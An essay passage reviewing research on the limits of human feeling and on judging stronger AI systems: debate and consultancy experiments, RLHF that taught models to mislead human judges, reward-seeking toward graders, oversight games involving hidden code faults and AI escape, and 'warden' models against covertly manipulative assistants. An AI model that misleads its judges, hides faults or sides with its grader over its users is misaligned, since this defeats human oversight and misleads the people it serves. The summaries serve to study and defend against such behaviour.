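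Larger studies have since failed to find the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes a 2024 replication attempt by Maier and others in which whether the victim was identified explained none of the variation in people's responses, with an upper bound of 0.3%. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) used 2,003 Americans to repeat an influential experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov. It found no difference between what people would give to one identified victim and to one unidentified victim, a result FORRT also records. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) had already reported that charity appeals about one victim worked no better than appeals about many.

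I would no longer rely on the identifiable-victim effect as a general fact about giving, though it may still occur in some conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found it in people in a bad mood but not in people in a good one. The failed replications don't show that people respond in proportion to the number of victims. Someone who gives the same amount for one girl as for millions of hungry people is as insensitive to scale as the shoppers in the bird study. The replications therefore count against the idea that feeling shrinks as the number of victims grows, but not against the idea that it reaches a ceiling.

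### Capacity or self-protection

Anders treated the limit on feeling mainly as one of capacity, and on the whole Slovic does too. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) writes that a life is highly valued when it is the only one in danger but loses that value when it is one of many. On this view, feeling responds most strongly to individuals.

Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, proposed that people hold back their compassion for many victims because they expect the feeling to overwhelm them or cost them money. In a preliminary study, 61 students rated helping eight children as more expensive than helping one. Such self-protection should appear only in people who have a reason to protect themselves and the skill to do it, whereas a limit on people's capacity to feel should affect everyone in much the same way.

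In the first of three main experiments, researchers showed 120 students one or eight children from Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan, and asked how much compassion they felt. Half the students knew they would also be asked how much they would donate. Those who did not expect this question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did expect it felt less for eight than for one, but the difference was not significant, so the experiment did not show that compassion falls as the number of victims grows.

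In the second experiment, 60 students who all expected such a request moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were. Those who scored well on a questionnaire about controlling emotions were less upset by eight children than by one, while those who scored badly showed no significant difference. Distress over the larger group stayed fairly low throughout, which suggests that the students had prevented it. If they had felt too much and then calmed themselves, it would have risen and then dropped.

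In the third experiment, researchers told some of 112 students to be detached and others to let themselves feel. Among the detached students, distress over one child grew during the minute, while distress over eight did not. Among the others, it grew at about the same rate in both cases. This is the best evidence that self-protection can produce the effect. Its weakness, which matters for Anders, is that the students who let themselves feel were not significantly more upset by eight children than the detached students were, and they were no more upset by eight children than by one.

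Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues repeated Cameron and Payne's first experiment with 1,177 Americans online and did not replicate its result (*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, 2022). People felt somewhat more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request, and they also felt worse after seeing eight. The team included Slovic and Västfjäll, whose explanation Cameron and Payne had challenged. The result is hard to reconcile with either pair's explanation, because compassion did not fall in either condition.

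This test was also flawed, since many people who had heard nothing about a donation expected a request anyway, perhaps because the pictures looked like charity advertisements. Hagman and colleagues regrouped people by what they said they had expected and still found no sign of self-protection. Skill at controlling emotions, measured with a short version of the earlier questionnaire, also did not change how people responded to the number of children. The researchers did not repeat the third experiment, and they accept that self-protection may play some part.

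The regrouping is also relevant to Anders's principle that what I cannot do anything about does not concern me. Cameron and Payne's first experiment was evidence against it, since students felt more for eight children when nobody was going to ask them for anything. In the replication, people who expected a request reported slightly more compassion. This result fits the principle better, although compassionate people may be more likely to expect a request.

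The dispute matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. In Ruvinsky's *The Emotions of Aid*, Cameron argues that if people choose how much to feel, others can try to get them to choose differently. Anders's exercises in moral imagination would then be easier than he feared, because people would need to stop holding back a feeling rather than stretch a rigid one. Anders partly allowed for this when he suspected that the belief in rigid feeling came from laziness. But even if Cameron is right, the experiments went no higher than eight victims, so they don't show that someone who stops holding back can feel for a hundred thousand.

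### Ways of widening the response

Comparing options makes judgements more consistent, as it did for the students who ranked three treatments, but it does not reliably make people more generous. Small and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kogut and Ritov let some donors choose between a single child and a group. These donors gave similar amounts to each, but they were less likely to give than donors who saw only the child or only the group, and their average gift was smaller.

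Presenting many victims as a unit worked better in the experiment with families, where people gave as much money to eight siblings as to one child. Donations still did not increase with the number of children, and each experimental group had only about 26 participants.

Another method, unit asking, is to ask donors how much they would give to help one child and then how much they would give to help the whole group. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports that this raised the amounts people were willing to donate in several studies, but did not increase their emotion in the two studies that tested for this. Pictures and personal details increased emotion, but mostly left donations unchanged and in one study lowered them. A better question can therefore partly make up for people's weak emotional response to large numbers, at least when the aim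 is to raise money. These results also mean that donations are a poor measure of feeling, which weakens much of the research on both sides.

Campaigners have tried to make large numbers visible. In 1994 one group placed 38,000 pairs of shoes around the US Capitol to represent a year of gunshot deaths. Nobody seems to have measured whether this changed what members of Congress felt. A photograph can have a large effect for a while. In September 2015 newspapers around the world printed a picture of Alan Kurdi, a small Syrian boy, lying drowned on a Turkish beach. Slovic and others later found that concern for Syrian refugees rose suddenly and soon faded.

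The laboratory experiments measured responses within minutes, so they cannot show how long any change lasts. They also did not really train participants. Anders had repeated exercises in mind, but Cameron and Payne gave participants only a few sentences telling them to let themselves feel, so his remedy remains largely untested.

### Helping and harming

Most of these experiments involved very little money. A participant could lose $5 or 70 kronor, and in many cases only named a sum without paying it. Responses to real disasters can be much larger. Västfjäll and colleagues mention that people gave more than $4 billion after Hurricane Katrina, which had vivid news coverage and many personal stories, though the damage exceeded $250 billion.

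The participants also had not harmed the children they read about, so they might feel sympathy but had no cause for remorse, the feeling Anders found missing in people who bomb cities. A small gift may reflect a reasonable doubt that it will help, while someone who presses a button knowing that the weapon works has no such doubt. Weapons workers also have wages, colleagues and orders, which a questionnaire does not reproduce.

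In an experiment closer to such decisions, Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students to imagine a derailed train leaking poisonous gas and choose between two plans. The first would kill either 40 or 60 people, with equal chances. The second would kill either 150 people or nobody, and about half the students chose it. For other students, the better outcome of the second plan included the death of one engineer, who was named as John Davis and shown in a photograph. Only 34% of them chose that plan, although one more possible death made little difference to the overall risk. The figure was 33% with two named engineers and 40% with three, a rise that was not statistically significant. One student explained that a specific death "made it seem all too real."

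Anders expected imagination to restrain people in this way. The restraint worked for one man and grew no stronger for two or three. The students who avoided the second plan because of John Davis chose one that was certain to kill at least 40 people, none of whom were given a name or a face.

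## Experiments on judging the work of a stronger AI

Judgements about whether an answer is correct are easier to study than feelings such as sadness about a death toll, because a researcher who knows the answer can count the mistakes. The psychologists who studied that sadness could only compare one group's answers with another's. Since 2022, AI researchers have run experiments in which a weaker judge, either a person or a small language model, assesses a system that knows more or can do more. Human judges have hardly improved since then, although the models used up to 2024 are long out of date.

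### People working with an unreliable assistant

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a model that is better at a task than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts, who then check how well they did.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version that used published answer keys instead of experts. They hired ten people, five for each of two tasks, to answer 100 four-option multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant. The questions in one task came from exams in specialised subjects, and those in the other concerned stories of about 5,000 words from the QuALITY collection. Participants had five minutes per question, though reading such a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes.

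| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or readers without a time limit (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either did alone. Participants learned to ask about each option in a separate conversation and compare the replies. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up. Neither tactic requires much knowledge of the subject.

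On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% when they had the model, which was more than their accuracy rose. Even when the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. The task was also easier than real oversight would be, because participants saw the correct answer after every question and could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best scorer in each group, who had beaten the model without help.

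### Two advisers instead of one

The assistant in that experiment made mistakes but had no reason to mislead anyone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested advisers who had such a reason. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story without being able to read the story. In a debate, two people who had read it each defended a different answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Advisers could show the judge short quotations, which software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team.

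Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser faced no opponent. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. Dishonest advisers in consultancies deceived the judge 40% of the time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage over consultancy (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy). GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges did better when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues concluded that debate improves as advisers become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. Comparing only two levels of skill gives weak evidence for a trend, but the judges' mistakes support it. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, which a better debater would find. In 52% of the consultancies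 that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and a better liar would hide it more thoroughly.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested how the persuasiveness of large language model (LLM) advisers affects judges' accuracy. They varied persuasiveness by, for example, having a model write 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help. With the strongest advisers, they were right 78% of the time in consultancy and 88% in debate. Model judges scored 48% without help, 54% in consultancy and 76% in debate. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

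This contrast is the best experimental argument for debate, since developers can expect AI systems to become more persuasive whether or not developers want them to. But the contrast depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't find out. The judges in both studies also lacked only a text, and could have closed the gap by reading for half an hour. Someone who faces an argument beyond their understanding can't close the gap so easily.

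### A judge with the facts but less skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and university-level science. For most of these, the judge and debaters had the same information and differed only in ability. All the judges were language models, and all but one were weaker than the debaters.

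Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because half of the advice is wrong by design. Judges answering alone are a harder baseline, and debate did little to improve on it when the judges already had all the information. One of the two middling judges became somewhat more accurate with a debate, and the other did not change significantly. The weakest judge did better alone, as did the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters. On questions about a text, every judge did best when it could read the text.

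Three rounds of debate also worked no better than one. This is slightly discouraging for the theory, which relies on repeated rounds to let a weak judge settle a very large dispute. But these models exchanged general arguments and did not have to narrow the dispute to one small claim, so the experiment did not test the debate theorem.

Kenton and colleagues then looked at cases in which the AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, as it would in ordinary use. On questions without a text, it chose correctly 84% of the time. When the AI was the judge's only adviser, it convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. A judge's high accuracy can therefore be misleading, because a judge who always agreed with such an adviser would be right 84%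 of the time without supervising anything. If developers used those verdicts for training, they would reward every mistake the adviser made.

### What training on approval selects for

Kenton and colleagues did not train any debaters, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured what happens when training rewards a judge's approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two small models. One answered questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the stories, a reward model learned from human ratings. In one version the ratings came from readers of similar arguments, and in another they came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare different chatbots' answers. For the programs, the researchers rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had written only two or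 three simple tests per program.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes and access to the story, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| | Stories, ratings of similar arguments | Stories, Chatbot Arena ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
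| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |
| All judgements that were mistaken | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The models' correctness barely changed. If c is the share of answers that are correct,

approval = c × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − c) × (share of wrong answers approved).

When the share of correct answers (c) stays the same, approval can rise only if people accept more of the right answers or more of the wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are correct and people consistently approve 80% of those. If their approval of wrong answers rises from 41% to 65%, total approval rises by 12 points, and someone who looked only at the approval figures would think the model had improved. In one version of the story task, judges ended up choosing the wrong one of two options 59% of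 the time, which is worse than chance.

The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so neither group had become careless. The models' work had changed. The story model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on running a few tests, which its faulty programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test the human judge had written but only 27% of the full set, while the faulty version from before training passed 58%.

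Nobody had told either model to mislead people. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem was therefore what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself.

This is the period's most important result for the evaluation gap because it shows that training can widen the gap by making the output harder to judge. In Wiener's terms, training increased the time people needed to understand the program but not the time they had. The readers' failure also partly resembles the calm that worried Anders, since more of them said they were completely certain of wrong answers after the model was trained. But they were trying to find the errors and received a bonus for each correct judgement. They also lacked time rather than ability, since other readers with no time limit had supplied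 the answer key. The experiment therefore concerns scarce attention, which is what "scalable oversight" meant in 2016.

Wen and colleagues' models had 7 billion parameters each, far fewer than commercial systems, and may have learned only a few tricks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a more general tendency in OpenAI's o3, a much more capable model. They took versions from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader.

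The 2026 result is more worrying because a model that tries to work out what its grader wants could adapt to any grader, whereas a trick that fools one set of raters may fail with the next. But the result doesn't show how often commercial models behave this way, since they normally receive safety training, or whether a person would notice.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model might also do better than the judgements it learns from. If it already knows the difference between a correct program and a faulty one, imperfect labels may be enough to show it which distinction its teacher has in mind. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. A much larger model then learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained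 another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered,

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy that learned from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest teachers, and for a given teacher it fell as the student grew stronger. Results were worst on the task closest to actual practice, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

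Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method is uncomfortable for an overseer, who has to encourage the system to overrule its instructions and trust it to do so in the right places.

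When the student was far stronger than the teacher, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the share recovered on language questions, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

### The missing answer key

All these experiments rely on answers that somebody already knows. The researchers weakened their judges by hiding a text, limiting the time or choosing a less capable model, but another person could still establish the correct answer. Nobody could do so if an AI system surpassed every expert. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this problem follows from the definition of scalable oversight, since the tasks that require it are those on which people struggle to evaluate performance.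 Researchers can therefore measure how well an oversight method works only on tasks that people could evaluate without it, given enough time and expertise.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by how often an adviser won the judge over, which doesn't require an answer key with the known answers. That figure could rise for both debaters and consultants. The researchers needed the key to discover that the judges were becoming more accurate in one case and less accurate in the other. A company that trained a system without a key would see approval grow either way.

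Judges can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish that they are right. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49).

Researchers can also plant a fault, so that they know the right answer, and see whether the judge finds it. But faults that arise unplanned may look different. Detectors that examine a model's internal activity scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. When Wen and colleagues tried such a detector on a model that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people, it did little better than guessing.

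Burns and colleagues give two more reasons their stand-in may be too easy. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may copy human errors more readily than their large model copied a small model's errors. Their large model had also been trained on a great deal of text by competent people, which in effect had already given it good answers, whereas no such text exists for abilities that no human has.

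Failures in these experiments probably carry over to judging a stronger AI better than successes do. If a small model can mislead programmers who have ten minutes, a far more capable one should be able to mislead them at least as easily. Debate is a partial exception, because it didn't help when GPT-4 was the debater but did help with better debaters.

### How success changes with the difference in ability

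Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for a rule for how oversight changes with scale, like the rules that let engineers apply wind-tunnel tests of small model aircraft to full-size ones. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat it, and gave each model a separate chess-style rating for each role. The difference between the two sides' ratings gives the chance of winning, through the same kind of formula that connects a reward model's scores to people's choices. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%.

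The researchers then compared skill at each game with general ability, measured by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena. They assumed that a model needs some minimum ability to play at all, that its skill then rises in a straight line, and that it levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. For oversight, it matters which role gains more from extra ability. In most of the debate tests, better judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a game about hidden faults in computer code, the attackers gained more than the overseers. This was partly because stronger attackers more often wrote a fault that worked, though they hid working faults no better than weaker attackers did.

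Engels and colleagues also calculated how likely oversight is to succeed when it runs through a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to succeed, so the chances multiply. A chain of three links that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds 51% of the time. For a total difference of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of links, they got the following figures.

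| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Even the figure for debate is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Engels and colleagues contrast these odds with standards in other industries, such as the American requirement that aircraft have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours.

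The percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest, because they come from fitted lines, not from matches across such a chain. In the code game, even the strongest attackers won only slightly more than half their matches against the weakest overseers, so the 10% depends heavily on extending the lines. The games are also artificial. A person would have found many of the code faults obvious, and a model that acts out an escape in a game may not be able to carry out a real one. Chatbot Arena ratings also reflect which answers people like. Wen and colleagues had used ratings from the same website to train a model that became more convincing without becoming more accurate, so part of any difference in "general ability" may be a difference in the ability to please. The study is most useful for its comparison of the games, which suggests that the design of the oversight task can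 matter as much as the overseer's ability.

### Persuasion and a second opinion

Consultancy became less reliable as the adviser became more persuasive, so it matters how persuasive AI systems now are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared them with skilled people, including professional fundraisers and debaters from world championships, in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, even than experts who chose their own topics, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems also raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

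Persuasion can win people over to something true, so it isn't the same as deception. More directly relevant to oversight, the AI systems had an advantage because they could produce a large amount of information very quickly. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human typing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Part of the danger to a judge may therefore come from volume, which rules can limit. Khan and colleagues had already capped each debate at 900 words, mainly because model judges favour longer arguments. Such a limit can protect a judge with limited attention, but it won't help one who cannot follow the argument at any speed.

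Another protection is an AI system that comments on the conversation. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each made four decisions while talking to an AI assistant. They chose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment, and decided how much access to give a coding program. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had secret instructions to steer the person towards a particular choice, usually a bad one. In half of the conditions, the researchers added a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and could privately warn the person but not block anything.

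The hostile assistant got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points for three of the decisions. For the choice of a job candidate, it was 19 points, which was not statistically significant. A weaker model may be able to help because spotting pressure or a misleading comparison takes less expertise than judging the advice itself.

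The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people followed its good advice 8.6 percentage points less often. How much this matters depends on how common hostile assistants are. If they made up one conversation in a hundred, then in 10,000 conversations a warden with these error rates would prevent about 35 manipulations and discourage about 850 sound decisions. The warden could still be worthwhile if the manipulations did great harm and the lost decisions mattered little. In the coding task, for instance, people who heeded a false alarm usually offered the program narrower access. But Wachowiak and colleagues did not train the hostile assistant to get past the warden. Such training would reward whatever the warden missed, as the 2024 training rewarded whatever the human judges missed.

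### How researchers rated these methods in 2026

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from AI companies and government safety institutes, agreed on research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They thought scalable oversight can contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low, but that people must stay involved. They warned that debate, and methods that give a weaker overseer more computing power, might not work for systems far beyond human ability.

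They considered it a central gap that nobody has verified that the AI systems supervising other AI systems share their developers' aims. Companies increasingly rely on such systems to oversee their own research. They also noted that models can now often detect when they are being evaluated, so even a test with a complete answer key may not show how a model behaves in use. Practice also lags well behind the experiments. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

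The contributors in Singapore asked for better debate protocols, for combinations of people and trusted weaker models, and for oversight that stays reliable when people make systematic errors. They also cautioned against assuming that all such work improves safety. A method that lets weak judges train stronger systems could help a company build systems that its staff can no longer monitor.

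## Recorded cases, from atomic tests to AI proofs and code

An experiment can isolate one shortfall at a time. Real events are messier, but they also help test whether the Promethean gap and the evaluation gap are one problem. If they are, they should usually occur together. Cases where people judge a device correctly but fail to take in what it does to others count against that view, as do cases where people can't judge an output that threatens nobody. In the atomic tests of 1945 and 1954, people made mistakes about both the bombs and their consequences, so the two kinds of mistake need to be separated first.

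### Trinity and Castle Bravo

The first atomic bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. Beforehand, the scientists each bet a dollar on how much energy it would release, measured in tons of TNT. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, chose 300 tons. Hans Bethe, who headed its theoretical division, chose 8,000, Edward Teller chose 45,000, and one physicist chose zero. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, which he chose because he arrived late and few numbers were left.

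They predicted the yield badly but measured it fairly well. Enrico Fermi, about ten miles away, dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed, saw it carry them about two and a half metres, and estimated 10,000 tons. The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor later worked from photographs of the fireball. The energy E of a very strong explosion is roughly

E ≈ ρR⁵ / t²,

where ρ is the density of the air and R is the radius of the fireball after t seconds. After 0.025 seconds the radius was about 130 metres, which gives about 7.4 × 10¹³ joules, or 18,000 tons of TNT. The US government long used a figure of 21,000 tons, and in 2021 scientists at Los Alamos revised it to 24,800, give or take 2,000. So a photograph and one line of algebra come within about a third of the best modern value. The wide spread of bets reflected ordinary ignorance about an untried device, and a single test removed most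 of it.

The physicist Arthur Compton recalled that in May 1945 Oppenheimer expected the bomb to kill about 20,000 people in a city, assuming they would take shelter when the raid began. At Hiroshima few people sheltered from a handful of planes, and the bomb killed at least 70,000. Oppenheimer had underestimated the bomb's effect, but a better assumption about air-raid behaviour would have corrected his estimate. Anders's complaint applies instead to someone who has the right number and still doesn't grasp it.

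The American test Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, went wrong in both its yield and its fallout. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, and they soon found that a form of lithium they had treated as inert had taken part in the reaction. Forecasts the night before had shown the winds turning towards inhabited islands, but the commanders went ahead. A bomb of the planned size would still have sent fallout in the same direction, though less of it.

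White ash fell for hours on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles to the east, outside the zone the United States had declared dangerous. All 23 men on board fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Fallout also reached people on Rongelap and other atolls, and the Americans did not evacuate them for at least two days.

At the end of March Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city and, when asked, confirmed that it could destroy metropolitan New York. He was right, and he said it matter-of-factly. Anders would have recognised the manner, but a calm answer at a press conference is poor evidence of what a man feels. In Japan, more than 30 million people had signed petitions against the bomb by late 1955, which is hard to reconcile with Anders's claim that the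 age was unable to fear. The fishermen may have made the danger easier to picture, although many of the signers also remembered Hiroshima and worried about the tuna they were eating.

Anders wrote in 1956 that nuclear tests were no longer experiments, because the laboratory had become as large as the globe. The Bravo test supports him in one practical respect, since nobody could learn the device's true yield without releasing the fallout. Testing the device therefore caused the harm that a test is meant to prevent.

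### The bomber pilot and Claude Eatherly

Anders's bomber pilot, who thought in flight about the $175 he owed on a refrigerator, is a case of the Promethean gap without an evaluation gap. He could tell without an expert that his plane and bombs worked. The story is weak evidence, however, because people under strain often think about small things, and a man may find it easier to tell an interviewer about his debt than about the people killed. If Cameron and Payne are right about self-protection, thinking about the refrigerator may even have been a way to suppress a feeling, which would mean that he was capable of having it.

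Anders thought he had found the opposite kind of man in Claude Eatherly, who piloted the weather plane that reported clear skies over Hiroshima on the morning of the attack and left before the bomb fell. After the war Eatherly forged cheques, committed robberies and spent long periods in psychiatric care. Anders wrote to him in 1959 at a veterans' hospital in Texas, and their letters appeared in English as *Burning Conscience* in 1962. Anders believed that Eatherly had committed his crimes to get the punishment that nobody would give him for Hiroshima. In a letter to President Kennedy, Anders contrasted Eatherly with Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the murder of Europe's Jews, who pleaded that he had been only a small part of a machine.

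The journalist William Bradford Huie attacked this account in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964). He reported that Eatherly had left the air force in 1947 after cheating on an exam and had then joined a scheme to attack Cuba. Huie found little sign that Eatherly felt guilty about Hiroshima before reporters became interested in him, and concluded that he had adopted the role his admirers offered him. Ronnie Dugger was more sympathetic in *Dark Star* (1967) and took Eatherly's remorse seriously.

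Eatherly's weather report was correct in either version, but the dispute makes his case weak evidence for any theory of feeling. If Dugger was closer to the truth, a man with a small share in a very large deed could feel remorse for it. That supports Anders's hope that people can expand their capacity to feel, though nobody can say whether Eatherly mourned 70,000 people or was haunted by a few. If Huie was right, Anders, who wanted people to imagine others more fully, misread a man he had corresponded with for two years because the man suited his argument.

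### A proof that no one had read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 lies at the other extreme. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which he had found with the company's model Claude, as 175,187 files in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A four-page note accompanied the files in place of a paper. Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), so probably no human understood the whole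 proof at that time.

A Lean proof consists of steps so small that a program called the kernel can check each one against fixed rules. A person can therefore accept the result without following the argument, if four conditions hold. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four conditions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier.

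1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a definition that experts had vetted. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people built it on their own machines and got the same exported file.
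3. The code has to prove that statement and not a slightly different one. Volunteers put the definition in a separate file, and two independent tools matched it to the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. The proof must not exploit an error in the kernel. Several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, also accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the work of checking the proof, which takes up about 62 gigabytes when exported. One checker got through its 1.47 million declarations in three and a quarter minutes on a large computer, and another took 28 minutes. Two older checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Five files hit a step limit in a third checker and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized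 Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reports running similar checks and finding no errors.

The fourth condition is most like the overseer's problem, since it allows for a prover that tries to fool the judge instead of doing the work. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good in 2026 at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people began to wonder whether an AI agent might use such a bug to pass off a false proof. He had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which was ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis and comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem.

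Mathematicians could therefore judge whether the proof was correct without being able to say why the theorem is true. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, put a written-out version at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said more than 250,000 but later called that figure a joke. By the time the article appeared, a team led by Luke Sernau at Anthropic had already used Claude to rewrite the proof in a version about 150 times shorter. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that leaves one bound unproved. Readers seem to be catching up, but they had not finished two weeks after the release.

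This only weakly resembles knowing without grasping in Anders's sense. The mathematicians lack an explanation, which Rubinstein and Holtz are already supplying in pieces, and no one has found an effect of the theorem that people ought to mourn or fear.

Within about a day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that also set out to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Although the human draft was far shorter than the AI proof, it was harder to certify because it was written in prose.

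Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had learned this from his own attempt to settle a well-known problem about magic squares. A reviewer declined to search his long manuscript for an error and advised him to write it out in Lean. When he did, with AI doing most of the typing, he had to state separately a claim he had passed over, and he saw that he had no proof of it. Fukui argues that human review now belongs before the proof, in choosing the formal statement, and after it, in working out why the theorem holds. That seems right for mathematics, but mathematics is a special case, since no one can look up a vetted definition of "this drug is safe enough".

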